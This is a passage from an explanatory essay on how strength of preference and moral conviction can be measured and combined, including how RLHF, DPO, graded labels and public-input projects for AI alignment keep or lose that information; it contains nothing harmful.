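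Asking people to spend time instead of money removes the advantage of wealth but gives one to people with free time. The retired nurse could easily spend an afternoon writing to the developer, whereas the nineteen-year-old may have exams and a job. The same task also takes some people less effort, since a fluent writer can produce a good letter in ten minutes. As Cavaillé and her co-authors point out, donations and effort tasks suit studies of one or two issues but are hard to extend to many, and a chatbot developer has to settle thousands.

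A developer can also infer strength from choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more consistently a labeler picks B in similar comparisons, the more that labeler values B over the alternative. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model of this kind to each person's choices in four datasets and used the results to calculate welfare. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. In data on trolley problems and on chatbot answers, with 2,387 annotators, they also disagreed about the direction.

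These sizes may not measure how much people care. A distracted labeler chooses inconsistently and so appears to care little, while one who applies a simple rule without much thought appears to care a lot. Treating the sizes as strength of feeling assumes that everyone's choices are equally random.

A system could also infer strength of feeling from conversations, treating capital letters, long complaints or repeated returns to a topic as signs of it. But some people write emphatically about everything, and others stay polite about things that matter a great deal to them. Once users learn that emphasis changes the model's behaviour, they also have a reason to exaggerate, so a measure that worked well on old conversations might fail on new ones.

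### Measuring moral conviction

None of these methods separates wanting something from thinking it right. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have developed questions specifically about moral conviction. In the two most common, people rate how closely their position is tied to their ideas of "fundamental right and wrong", and how far it reflects their central moral convictions. They answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", and the researcher averages the answers. Some of the studies in *Moral and religious convictions* also included questions about whether the position was "based on moral principle" or "a moral stance". The questions mention no particular moral view, so a supporter and an opponent of capital punishment can both score 5.

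*Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* used separate questions for moral conviction and attitude strength. To measure importance, it asked participants how much they cared about their position and how important it was to them personally. To measure certainty, it asked how sure they were that they were correct. Answers to the two moral conviction questions agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far answers to related questions move together and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.83 and 0.87 for same-sex marriage, gun control and capital punishment. This shows that people answer the two questions consistently, but it doesn't show that a high score means the same thing for everyone.

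Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in their review *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, conclude that moral convictions are psychologically distinct from strong attitudes that have no moral basis. People experience moral convictions as universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these convictions. A football fan, by contrast, can care enormously about his club and be certain it is the best without believing that rival supporters are doing anything wrong. Other psychologists group moral conviction with certainty, importance and knowledge, as in a list of eleven predictors of attitude strength reported in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*. The two views are compatible, since a moral basis can make an attitude stronger without being the same thing as its strength.

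These questions would help a developer find out how many of the forty want the warning for their own use. The nurse would probably score 5, but someone with a moral view about her own conduct would too, so the developer would also have to ask whom the view concerns. The developer also can't sensibly add the score to other people's wants. A 5 means that the nurse connects her position very closely with right and wrong, not that losing would be five times as bad for her as for someone who scored 1.

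### People who refuse to trade

Some people have no finite number to report. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls values that people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods *sacred values*. Most parents, for example, would find an offer to buy their child insulting, however large the sum. In studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges found that adding money to a proposed peace deal could make people more hostile to the deal if they regarded the disputed issue as sacred. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* similarly describes moral convictions as resistant to cost–benefit analysis.

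A refusal of this kind conflicts with the theory behind utility numbers. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot must never mock his religion. Give the chatbot's present answers a value of 0, better answers to all his other questions a value of 1, and mockery a value of $M$. If he would accept the better answers together with a probability $\varepsilon$ of mockery, then

$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 1 + \varepsilon M \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad M \ge -\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

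If he refuses a chance of one in a billion, $M$ must be below about minus one billion. If he refuses every chance above zero, no finite $M$ is low enough.

Giving mockery the lowest score on a ten-point scale therefore understates his view. Scoring it as minus infinity lets him decide every question that carries any risk of mockery, and if another user feels the same way about censoring religious satire, the sum is undefined. Measuring his conviction in money gives two conflicting results, because the amount he would pay to prevent the mockery is limited by what he owns, but no payment would persuade him to accept it.

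Some refusals may be less absolute than they sound. If a person says nothing could compensate him for seeing offensive jokes, but he already uses a search engine that occasionally shows them, his behaviour suggests that he gives avoiding them a very large weight, not an infinite one. A person may also refuse because he can't rank the outcomes at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data used in AI alignment generally force people to pick one of two alternatives without letting them call the two incomparable. A labeler who can't compare the alternatives can then produce the same data as one who slightly prefers the first.

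### Would people give the same answer tomorrow?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In one case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one such dependent, but had waited two years longer and could work more hours after the transplant. Six such cases recurred among the sixty in each session, and the researchers changed the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

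The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. On average, they changed their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time in the three controversial cases and at least 99% of the time in three easy ones. Since "usual" means whichever answer a person gave more often, even someone who tossed a coin would score above 50%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

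These changes don't look like simple carelessness. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answer more often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. This supports inferring strength from consistency, at least when comparing one person's own preferences.

But people's general approach also shifted. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and used it to predict that person's choice in every possible case. In the larger study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of cases, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models of different people used all of their sessions. For simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, agreement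 was about 89%, so imperfect fitting explains only part of the disagreement between a real person's sessions.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people, each of whom completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and were least stable when some differences favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, while others varied more randomly. Averaging several answers helps if the changes are noise, but if someone has changed her mind, the average includes a view she has given up.

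Both studies recorded only which patient people chose. A rating of how strongly someone prefers a patient can vary even when the choice stays the same, so strength may be less stable than choice, though neither study tested this. Preferences held with conviction may be somewhat more stable. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes people see as moral tend to be more stable over time, but that the size of the effect varies by topic.

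### Why choices don't give a common unit

Suppose the developer overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly what everyone would choose in every situation, including gambles. Take a user called Ana, who likes answer X best, Z next and Y least. Give X a score of 100 and Y a score of 0. If she is indifferent between getting Z for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Y, Z gets 60. But the scores 10, 6 and 0 describe the same choices equally well, and so do 50, 10 and −50. In general, if $u_i$ represents person $i$'s choices, so does

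$$v_i(x) = a_i u_i(x) + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

The zero point $b_i$ doesn't affect how options rank when scores are added up, because it shifts every option's total by the same amount. The problem is the unit $a_i$, which acts as the weight that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Ana's choices don't fix her unit relative to anyone else's.

In a passage quoted by Caradonna and Raines, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people can both measure to relate their units of utility. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in unit and zero, but anyone can compare them by putting both thermometers in the same boiling water.

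The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between people rest on value judgements rather than observation. Harsanyi thought that people could make them by imagining themselves with someone else's tastes and circumstances. This works only if everyone who does the exercise reaches the same result, and *Fair Utilitarianism* calls that assumption much disputed. Sen and later theorists worked out which decision rules become possible once comparisons are available. According to Caradonna and Raines, critics complained that this work did not explain when such comparisons are justified.

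Everyday life suggests that Robbins's view is incomplete. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out, people very often seem able to compare the strength of preferences. Hardly anyone doubts that a diner with a severe nut allergy cares more about the ingredients list than a diner who finds nuts slightly dull. That judgement draws on knowledge of bodies and circumstances as well as choices, and a developer may have very little of this knowledge about anonymous users.

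Caradonna and Raines's own proposal is to look for an outside thing after all. They call a set of utilities comparable if some standard change to the world, available in different amounts $t$, raises everyone's utility by exactly $t$:

$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t \quad \text{for every person } i,$$

where $\varphi_t(x)$ is situation $x$ with $t$ units of the change added. For example, suppose that each user values every extra free message per day equally, whatever else the chatbot does. Messages can then serve as the unit, and someone who would give up three of them to get B instead of A has a strength of 3.

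The unit has to be something everybody wants more of, so if no change would please everyone, there is no common unit. There may also be several candidates, and the choice between them can change which decision has the highest total utility. Caradonna and Raines don't claim that comparable utilities reflect what people actually feel. A free message might mean far more to the nineteen-year-old than to the nurse, and the equation would still hold. Their theory shows when it is consistent to treat people's utilities as having one unit, but someone still has to defend the choice of that unit.

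### Rescaling everyone's scores

A simpler approach is to apply the same formula to everyone's scores. AI researchers already do this when they learn what individuals value. One method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales the weights that each person puts on the features of an outcome so that they add up to 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, but doesn't rescale them to fill that range, so a user with utilities of 0.50 and 0.51 still counts for very little. It also assumes that utilities are comparable between users.

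*Range normalisation* gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1:

$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min_y u_i(y)}{\max_y u_i(y) - \min_y u_i(y)}.$$

*Variance normalisation* gives everyone's scores the same spread. If $\mu_i$ is the average of person $i$'s scores over $m$ options, it uses

$$\tilde{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_y \left(u_i(y) - \mu_i\right)^2.$$

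Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave that name to the rule that derives each person's utilities from choices between gambles, range-normalises them, and chooses the option with the highest total, $\sum_i \hat{u}_i(x)$.

Suppose that Ana and two other users, Ben and Chi, score three possible answers:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
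| Chi | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| **Sum of raw scores** | **100** | 20 | 75 |
| **First places** | 1 | **2** | 0 |
| **Sum after range normalisation** | 1.0 | 2.0 | **2.1** |
| **Sum after variance normalisation** | −1.57 | 0.65 | **0.92** |

X wins on raw scores only because of Ana. Y is the most common first choice. Z is nobody's favourite but wins under both kinds of normalisation because all three people like it fairly well relative to their own best and worst options.

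Each rule assumes something about strength of feeling. Adding raw scores treats Ana's preference for X over Y as ten times as strong as Ben's opposite preference. Counting first places treats strength as unknown or irrelevant. Range normalisation makes the gap between best and worst the same size for everyone, and variance normalisation equalises the typical spread of each person's scores.

### What the other options do to the scale

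Dhillon and Mertens derived their rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of Arrow's conditions, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. They argued that any meaningful comparison of strength has to violate this condition, because evidence that Ana prefers X to Y more strongly than Ben prefers Y to X must come from how they compare X and Y with other options. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* derives the same rule from different axioms, which concern how a planner should trade a higher chance of one person's favourite outcome against a higher chance of another's.

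The drawback is that an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, W, which Ana scores at −100 and the others at 0. Ana's scale now runs from −100 to 100, so X, Y and Z become 1, 0.5 and 0.8 for her. Y's total rises to 2.5 and Z's to 2.3, so Y wins, although W gets 0 and nobody has changed their mind about the original answers. Adding W also changes the winner from Z to Y under variance normalisation. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some control over how much each person's preferences count.

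One response is to normalise each person's preferences across all the decisions they might face. *Statistical normalization methods* calls this a "broad" method, while a "narrow" method rescales preferences separately for each decision. The article is mainly about uncertainty between moral theories, but the same formulas apply to people. Narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in successive decisions. They also treat each person as having the same amount at stake in every decision. A broad method avoids both problems, but it requires knowing how a person's preferences in one decision compare with their preferences in all the others, and the article acknowledges that decision-makers often won't know this.

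There is also more than one fair-looking formula. Sen objected in 1970 that scaling each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their scores sum to 1 is just as symmetrical as range normalisation. In the example, both methods pick Z. But if Chi gives Z a 7.9 instead of a 9, range normalisation picks Y by 2 to 1.99, while Sen's alternative still picks Z by about 1.19 to 1.18.

*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours variance normalisation, on the grounds that it best captures the idea of giving everyone an "equal say". It objects that range normalisation favours people who sort everything into two categories. Suppose that Dev scores five answers at 100 and five at 0, while Eve scores one at 100, one at 0, four at 55 and four at 45. If the choice is between one answer that Dev scores at 100 and Eve at 45, and another that he scores at 0 and she scores at 55, Dev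 has ten times Eve's influence under range normalisation. Variance normalisation reduces this to about four and a half times, which still gives Dev a large advantage for using only the extreme scores.

### Does rescaling erase real differences?

The main objection to all these formulas is that some people care more than others. If Ana's scores are on the same scale as Ben's and Chi's, X is the welfare optimum, and normalising leads to Z, which produces 25 points less welfare. Normalising also gives a person who is nearly indifferent between all the options as much influence as someone whose life depends on the outcome.

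Supporters of normalisation can defend it in three ways. They might claim that everyone's best and worst options are equally far apart, but this is hard to believe about any particular list of answers. They might accept that people differ but argue that it is fair to limit the influence of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise decide everything. They would then have to accept some loss of welfare. Or they might hold that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, in which case normalising removes no real differences and is just a reasonable way to reach agreement.

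None of these defences solves the comparison problem, but it may matter less than it seems, because a decision often depends on only a rough comparison. Suppose that Ana's true scores on Ben and Chi's scale are $k$ times 10, 0 and 6. The totals are then $10k$ for X, 20 for Y and $6k + 15$ for Z. Z is best when $k$ is between about 0.83 and 3.75, and X is best only above that range. A developer who is confident that Ana cares somewhere between about as much as the others and three times as much can choose Z without knowing the exact figure.

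The same is true of the hundred users. If the forty care $r$ times as much as the sixty, B has the higher total whenever $r$ is more than 1.5, so the developer doesn't have to show that $r$ is exactly 3. Repeated ratings, interviews and some knowledge of people's circumstances might be enough to show that $r$ is well above 1.5. They would be much less useful if the plausible values of $r$ ran from 1 to 2.

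## How much strength of preference survives in AI training?

In the earlier RLHF example, A won 60% of the comparisons because each of the hundred people always picked the answer they preferred. Real labelers are less consistent, and ordinary RLHF gets all its information about strength of preference from that inconsistency. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, perhaps because she skimmed one of the answers, while someone who strongly prefers B will choose it nearly every time.

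### Strength as consistency

Write $\sigma(d)$ for the chance, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person with a preference of strength $d$ picks the answer they prefer. With strengths of 1 and 3, A's share of the labels is

$$0.6\,\sigma(1) + 0.4\,(1 - \sigma(3)) \approx 0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.047 \approx 0.46.$$

So B wins with 54% of the labels even though A has more supporters, because A's supporters choose B more than a quarter of the time and B's supporters hardly ever choose A.

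This result is fragile. If everyone's preferences become twice as strong, B's supporters still care three times as much as A's supporters do, but A gets 53% of the labels and wins.

| Strengths (A's side, B's side) | A's supporters choose A | B's supporters choose B | A's share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 62% | 82% | 45% |
| 1 and 3 | 73% | 95% | 46% |
| 2 and 6 | 88% | 99.8% | 53% |
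| 10 and 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 60% |

B maximizes welfare in every row, but A starts winning when the strengths are about 1.6 times their original values. In the last row, the labels are indistinguishable from a simple majority vote.

More careful labeling has the same effect as stronger preferences, so a developer who wrote clearer instructions could change the winner from B to A, the worse choice, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

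### Why one person's influence levels off

An indifferent labeler picks each answer half the time, so a labeler with a preference of strength $d$ adds $\sigma(d) - 0.5$ to their favourite's expected share. This is 0.23 for a strength of 1 and 0.45 for a strength of 3, and it never exceeds 0.5. Someone with a strength of 3 therefore counts about twice as much as someone with a strength of 1, and someone with a strength of 300 counts only 2.2 times as much.

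This ceiling can stop a minority's strength of preference from affecting the result. If each of the sixty has a strength above 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5), each adds more than a third of a label, and together they add more than 20. The forty can add at most 20 between them, so A wins however strongly they prefer B.

A developer who worries about utility monsters might welcome some ceiling on each person's influence, but this ceiling results from how consistently people answer, not from a judgment that it is fair.

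When labelers choose one answer almost every time, a few labels can also greatly change the fitted model's predictions. Suppose labelers choose A over a rude answer, R, 99% of the time, and choose B over R equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating B are the odds of A beating R multiplied by the odds of R beating B, so the model predicts a tie. If A's figure is 99.9% instead, the odds become $999 \times \tfrac{1}{99}$, or about 10 to 1, and the model predicts that A beats B 91% of the time. In a thousand comparisons, the difference between 99% and 99.9% is nine labels, so the prediction about A and B depends on nine labels about an answer that almost nobody wants. Direct comparisons of A with B would correct the prediction, but developers have labels for very few of the possible pairs.

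*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) identifies where this sensitivity arises in the Bradley–Terry model and in its extension to longer rankings. Its experiments also found it in language models trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The paper concludes that developers face a trade-off between robustness and representing dominant preferences, and suggests that asking people to compare three or more answers at a time could help. The sensitivity makes it harder to recover intensity from choices, because a few stray labels distort the strongest preferences most.

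### The same labels can come from different people

A would also get a 46% share if a hundred people all preferred B very slightly, each with a strength of 0.17. B's total advantage would then be 17, compared with 60 in the original example. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the curve linking strength of preference to choice isn't a straight line. Two populations can then produce identical win rates but differ in welfare, even with unlimited data and only two answers to compare.

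Asking each person more than once would help. If the hundred people answered the same question twice, with fresh noise each time, they would repeat their first answer about 73% of the time in the original example, but only about 50% of the time if they all had a strength of 0.17. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people in a population. How long a person takes to choose can also indicate strength. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two answers.

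When there are many answers, RLHF with enough data and a flexible enough reward model ranks them by the chance that each beats a randomly drawn rival, which is a version of the Borda count from the 23-voter example. According to Halpern and colleagues, this favours broad acceptability over depth of support. A bland answer that everyone finds acceptable may outrank one that a few people badly need.

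The ranking also depends on which competing answers the developer happens to sample. A language model usually generates the answers, and it may produce ten paraphrases of one but only a single version of another. Adding near-copies can change the rewards of all the answers, much as adding the unwanted answer W changed the winner in the example with Ana, Ben and Chi.

### How much welfare can this lose?

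*Distortion of AI Alignment* works out the worst case. With utilities between 0 and 1, it assumes that a person who sees a gap of $g$ between two answers picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\eta g)$. A high $\eta$ means consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, no method of training can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

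when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 for $\eta = 1$, 2.5 for $\eta = 5$ and 5 for $\eta = 10$.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Take $\eta = 5$ and suppose that 20% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority picks the special answer over any rival 99% of the time, and the majority picks the rival 62% of the time. These effects nearly cancel, so every answer wins about half its comparisons and the labels don't show which answer is special. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. A developer who picks an answer at random from a long list will probably get less than half the available welfare.

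Noise in people's choices helps. If people always chose their preferred answer, the unavoidable distortion would grow roughly as the square root of the number of answers, even for the best randomised rules and with everyone's utilities normalised. With noise, this distortion has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of answers. In a follow-up paper, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note that comparisons stop revealing intensity altogether as choices become deterministic.

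If there is no limit on how far training can move the model from its original behaviour, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ for large $\eta$, twice that of the best possible method. In practice, developers penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\eta$.

In the following example, an intense minority has far too *much* influence. Users compare three answers, X, Y and Z, and nearly all comparisons involve Z. Almost everyone gives X a utility of 0.1, Y a utility of 0 and Z a utility of 1. One person in 5,000 gives Y a utility of 1 and both X and Z a utility of 0. With $\eta = 10$, the majority picks X over Z about 12 times in 100,000, and Y over Z about 5 times in 100,000. The minority picks Y over Z nearly every time, which adds about 20 wins per 100,000 and brings Y's total to about 25, compared with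 12 for X. RLHF therefore gives Y a higher reward than X. If the original model hardly ever produces Z and the penalty keeps Z rare, training shifts the model towards Y, even though X's average utility across users is 500 times Y's.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* constructs this kind of case by having labelers compare answers very different from those the model tends to give. It is an open question how badly RLHF can do when those two sets of answers match.

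*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this failure. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average in direct comparisons, rather than giving each answer a reward. Its distortion never exceeds the minimum above, with or without the penalty. But it uses the same labels as RLHF, so it can't recover strength of preference that they don't contain. With only two answers and no penalty, it picks whichever gets more than half the labels, so it too would switch from B to A when the hundred users' strengths doubled.

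Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups of users whom the system can tell apart, for example by their settings. Their method trains one model that responds differently to different groups, and ensures that no group does much worse than the limit, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with separate ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

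These figures suggest that ordinary disagreements can cause much smaller losses than the worst cases allow. Coffee is an easy case, though, because people don't usually mind what strangers drink. The method measures how much people like the answers they receive themselves, so it wouldn't count the retired nurse's conviction about what the chatbot tells other people.

### Asking labelers what an improvement is worth

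Developers can ask people how strong their preferences are instead of inferring strength from noise. Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers have to ask, because comparisons alone can't guarantee the best model even when only one person's preferences matter. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts. The first gives the better medical advice and the second writes the better poem. One possible developer cares more about medicine and another cares more about poetry, but they agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. Any training method that uses only those data must choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

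The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones when nearly all labelers share them. Almost every labeler will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both improvements win nearly 100% of their comparisons, so the model treats them as equally large.

For over 25,000 pairs of answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to swap the worse answer for the better one. This reportedly took 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. In one example, a labeler gave a high value (6.34) to replacing an error message with a proper list of data structures. In another, the value of a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was 0.13. The researchers then adapted DPO to fit these amounts and compared the adapted version with ordinary DPO.

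In the most direct test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. The published percentages imply that, of the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model in 32, training on choices did so in 4, and the labeler had no preference in the other 12.

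The researchers also trained a full-sized chatbot with each method. They couldn't ask people for an overall verdict on these models, so they used several substitutes:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
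| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a standard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments hardly changed how often the model gave the preferred answer, but they did change which cases it got right. It improved on the more important ones and lost 11 points on style. Anyone who wants to count strength should expect this, since giving up some polish to avoid serious mistakes is the right trade if the labelers' amounts are accurate.

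However, the amounts were hypothetical, so labelers had no financial reason to be careful or honest. More importantly for the hundred users, Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy only the developer's preference, and say explicitly that they aren't combining the preferences of different people. They also suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This is essentially variance normalisation, so it removes any general difference in how much labelers care.

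### Ballots with one strong gap

Some people may find it hard to put a number on a preference but easy to say "much better". Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, study ballots on which voters rank the options and can also mark where their preference drops sharply. In their example, a vegetarian ranks four restaurants and marks a large gap between the second and the third, because the bottom two have little she can eat.

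If Meera marks a gap between $x$ and $y$, her utility for $y$ is at most $\alpha$ times her utility for $x$, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $y$ is worth at most half as much to her as $x$. Each voter's utilities are normalised to add up to 1, so marking a gap can't give Meera a larger total than anyone else.

Kahng and colleagues then ask how much a rule can lose by ignoring the marks. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. Without the marks, the groups look alike, so at least one favourite has no more than a 10% chance of winning. Now suppose the group with that favourite marks a large gap after every option, and nobody else marks any. The other voters may be indifferent between all the options. In that case, the sensible choice is the favourite of the group that cares, but a rule that ignores the marks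 probably won't choose it.

The loss from ignoring the marks grows with the square root of the number of options for rules that can use randomness, and at least in proportion to the number of options for rules that can't. The guaranteed losses are smaller than these growth rates suggest. With 100 options and $\alpha = 0.5$, the proof for randomised rules guarantees only that ignoring the marks can increase distortion by a factor of 1.25. With 10,000 options, the factor is 12.5. People choosing a restaurant wouldn't have that many options, but a chatbot can produce far more than 10,000 different replies to the same prompt.

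Voluntary marking doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, because voters might not mark anything. Requiring voters to mark every large gap doesn't improve the growth rate for randomised rules either. Marks help when people with strong preferences use them honestly, but Kahng and colleagues leave open how marks affect strategic voting.

### Graded labels in practice

AI companies have collected something similar to these marks for years. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta asked labelers whether the answer they chose was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. It used the grade as a margin $m$ in the loss that the reward model had to minimise,

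$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big),$$

with a larger $m$ for a stronger grade. This pushed the rewards of two answers further apart when a labeler saw a big difference between them. Meta found that the margin made the reward model for helpfulness more accurate, but removed it for Llama 3 (2024) because the benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. It continued to collect grades and used them to discard pairs in which the two answers were similar.

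NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference dataset (2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that the second answer is much better and 0 means that the two are about the same. A developer could count a grade of 3 as three ordinary comparisons. If the forty gave B a 3 and the sixty gave A a 1, B would win, and an exaggerator could at most triple her influence. But "much better" doesn't necessarily express a preference exactly three times as strong as "slightly better", which is one reason Whitfill and Slocum preferred money.

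Companies also collect these grades for purposes other than measuring conviction. Meta judged its margin by whether it made the reward model more accurate, which treats the grades as evidence of how much better one answer is. A labeler who writes "slightly better" may mean that the two answers are nearly equal in quality, even if the small difference matters a lot to her.

The best direct comparison of finer and coarser scales comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at a 2026 conference. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics, using five-point scales for toxicity and several other qualities. They trained seven language models on each of three versions of the toxicity ratings. One kept all five points, one reduced them to disagree, neutral and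 agree, and one dropped the neutral ratings to leave only agree and disagree. The five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than the binary ones. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes.

The first result is some evidence that degrees contain useful information, although the binary version also had fewer ratings because it left out the neutral ones. But the outcome was toxicity, as scored by another AI model, and less toxicity doesn't necessarily mean more welfare. The raters were also judging how toxic an answer was, so someone could strongly agree that a joke was toxic without much minding if the chatbot told it. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the ratings don't show whether men saw less harm or used the scale differently.

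### What public-input exercises record

Labelers usually work for the developer, and several projects have tried to involve a wider public. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) explain in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that ordinary comparisons are a poor way to do this because they don't show how strongly a person holds a preference, why they hold it, or whether they are thinking of themselves or of everyone. RLHF therefore treats a deep moral commitment the same as a surface-level preference.

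When a survey asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to describe in writing how an AI system should behave, truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People disagreed outright about some matters, such as safety guardrails. Many also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction is close to the question of whether to include a warning about eating disorders.

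Open answers like these can show how strongly a person holds a preference, because they can write "never" or "ideally". But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded each mention of a value only as positive, mixed or negative. The answers averaged 40 words and probably reflected whatever came to mind first, so mentioning a value is weak evidence of caring about it.

The company Anthropic ran one of the best-known exercises, Collective Constitutional AI, with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, so their votes didn't record how strongly they felt. The organisers chose principles that had support across groups with different opinions, so, like the Borda count, the process favoured broad support over intense support.

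OpenAI's collective alignment project (2025) asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to contentious prompts and explain their choices. OpenAI then compared the results with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The rankings are ordinal, but the written explanations may be more useful because they could show whether someone like the nurse is thinking of herself or of strangers. Other projects, such as Inclusive.AI, have given participants a budget of votes to spread across issues.

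Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, deliberately replace strength of preference with judgments about which values are wiser. In their trial, 500 Americans talked to a chatbot about how it should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot helped each participant describe the value behind their view. Participants then read stories about a person who had moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. These judgments form a *moral graph*, in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser. The values with the most support of this kind guide the model.

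A moral graph does not count how strongly the nurse feels about the warning. Her value wins if enough people judge that adopting it would make them wiser, including some who began by thinking that a chatbot should give users what they ask for. This works better for convictions than adding up intensities, because certainty alone adds no weight. It works less well for plain wants. A user who needs the warning for her own recovery has a strong claim whether or not anyone thinks her values are wise, but a moral graph does not record how much she would lose without it.

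## What happens when people can exaggerate?

If stronger reports count for more, people have a reason to overstate how strongly they feel. Suppose three users are deciding how long the warning about eating disorders should be. Their ideal lengths are 30, 40 and 50 words, and each wants the result to be as close to their own ideal as possible. The developer averages these and gets 40. But if the first user asks for 0 words instead of 30, the average falls to 30, her ideal length.

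The others can do the same. If requests can run from 0 to 100 words, the three settle at 0, 20 and 100, where nobody has a reason to change their request, and the average is 40 again. If requests can run up to 200, they settle at 0, 0 and 150, and the average is 50, so the length of the warning depends on the scale the developer chose.

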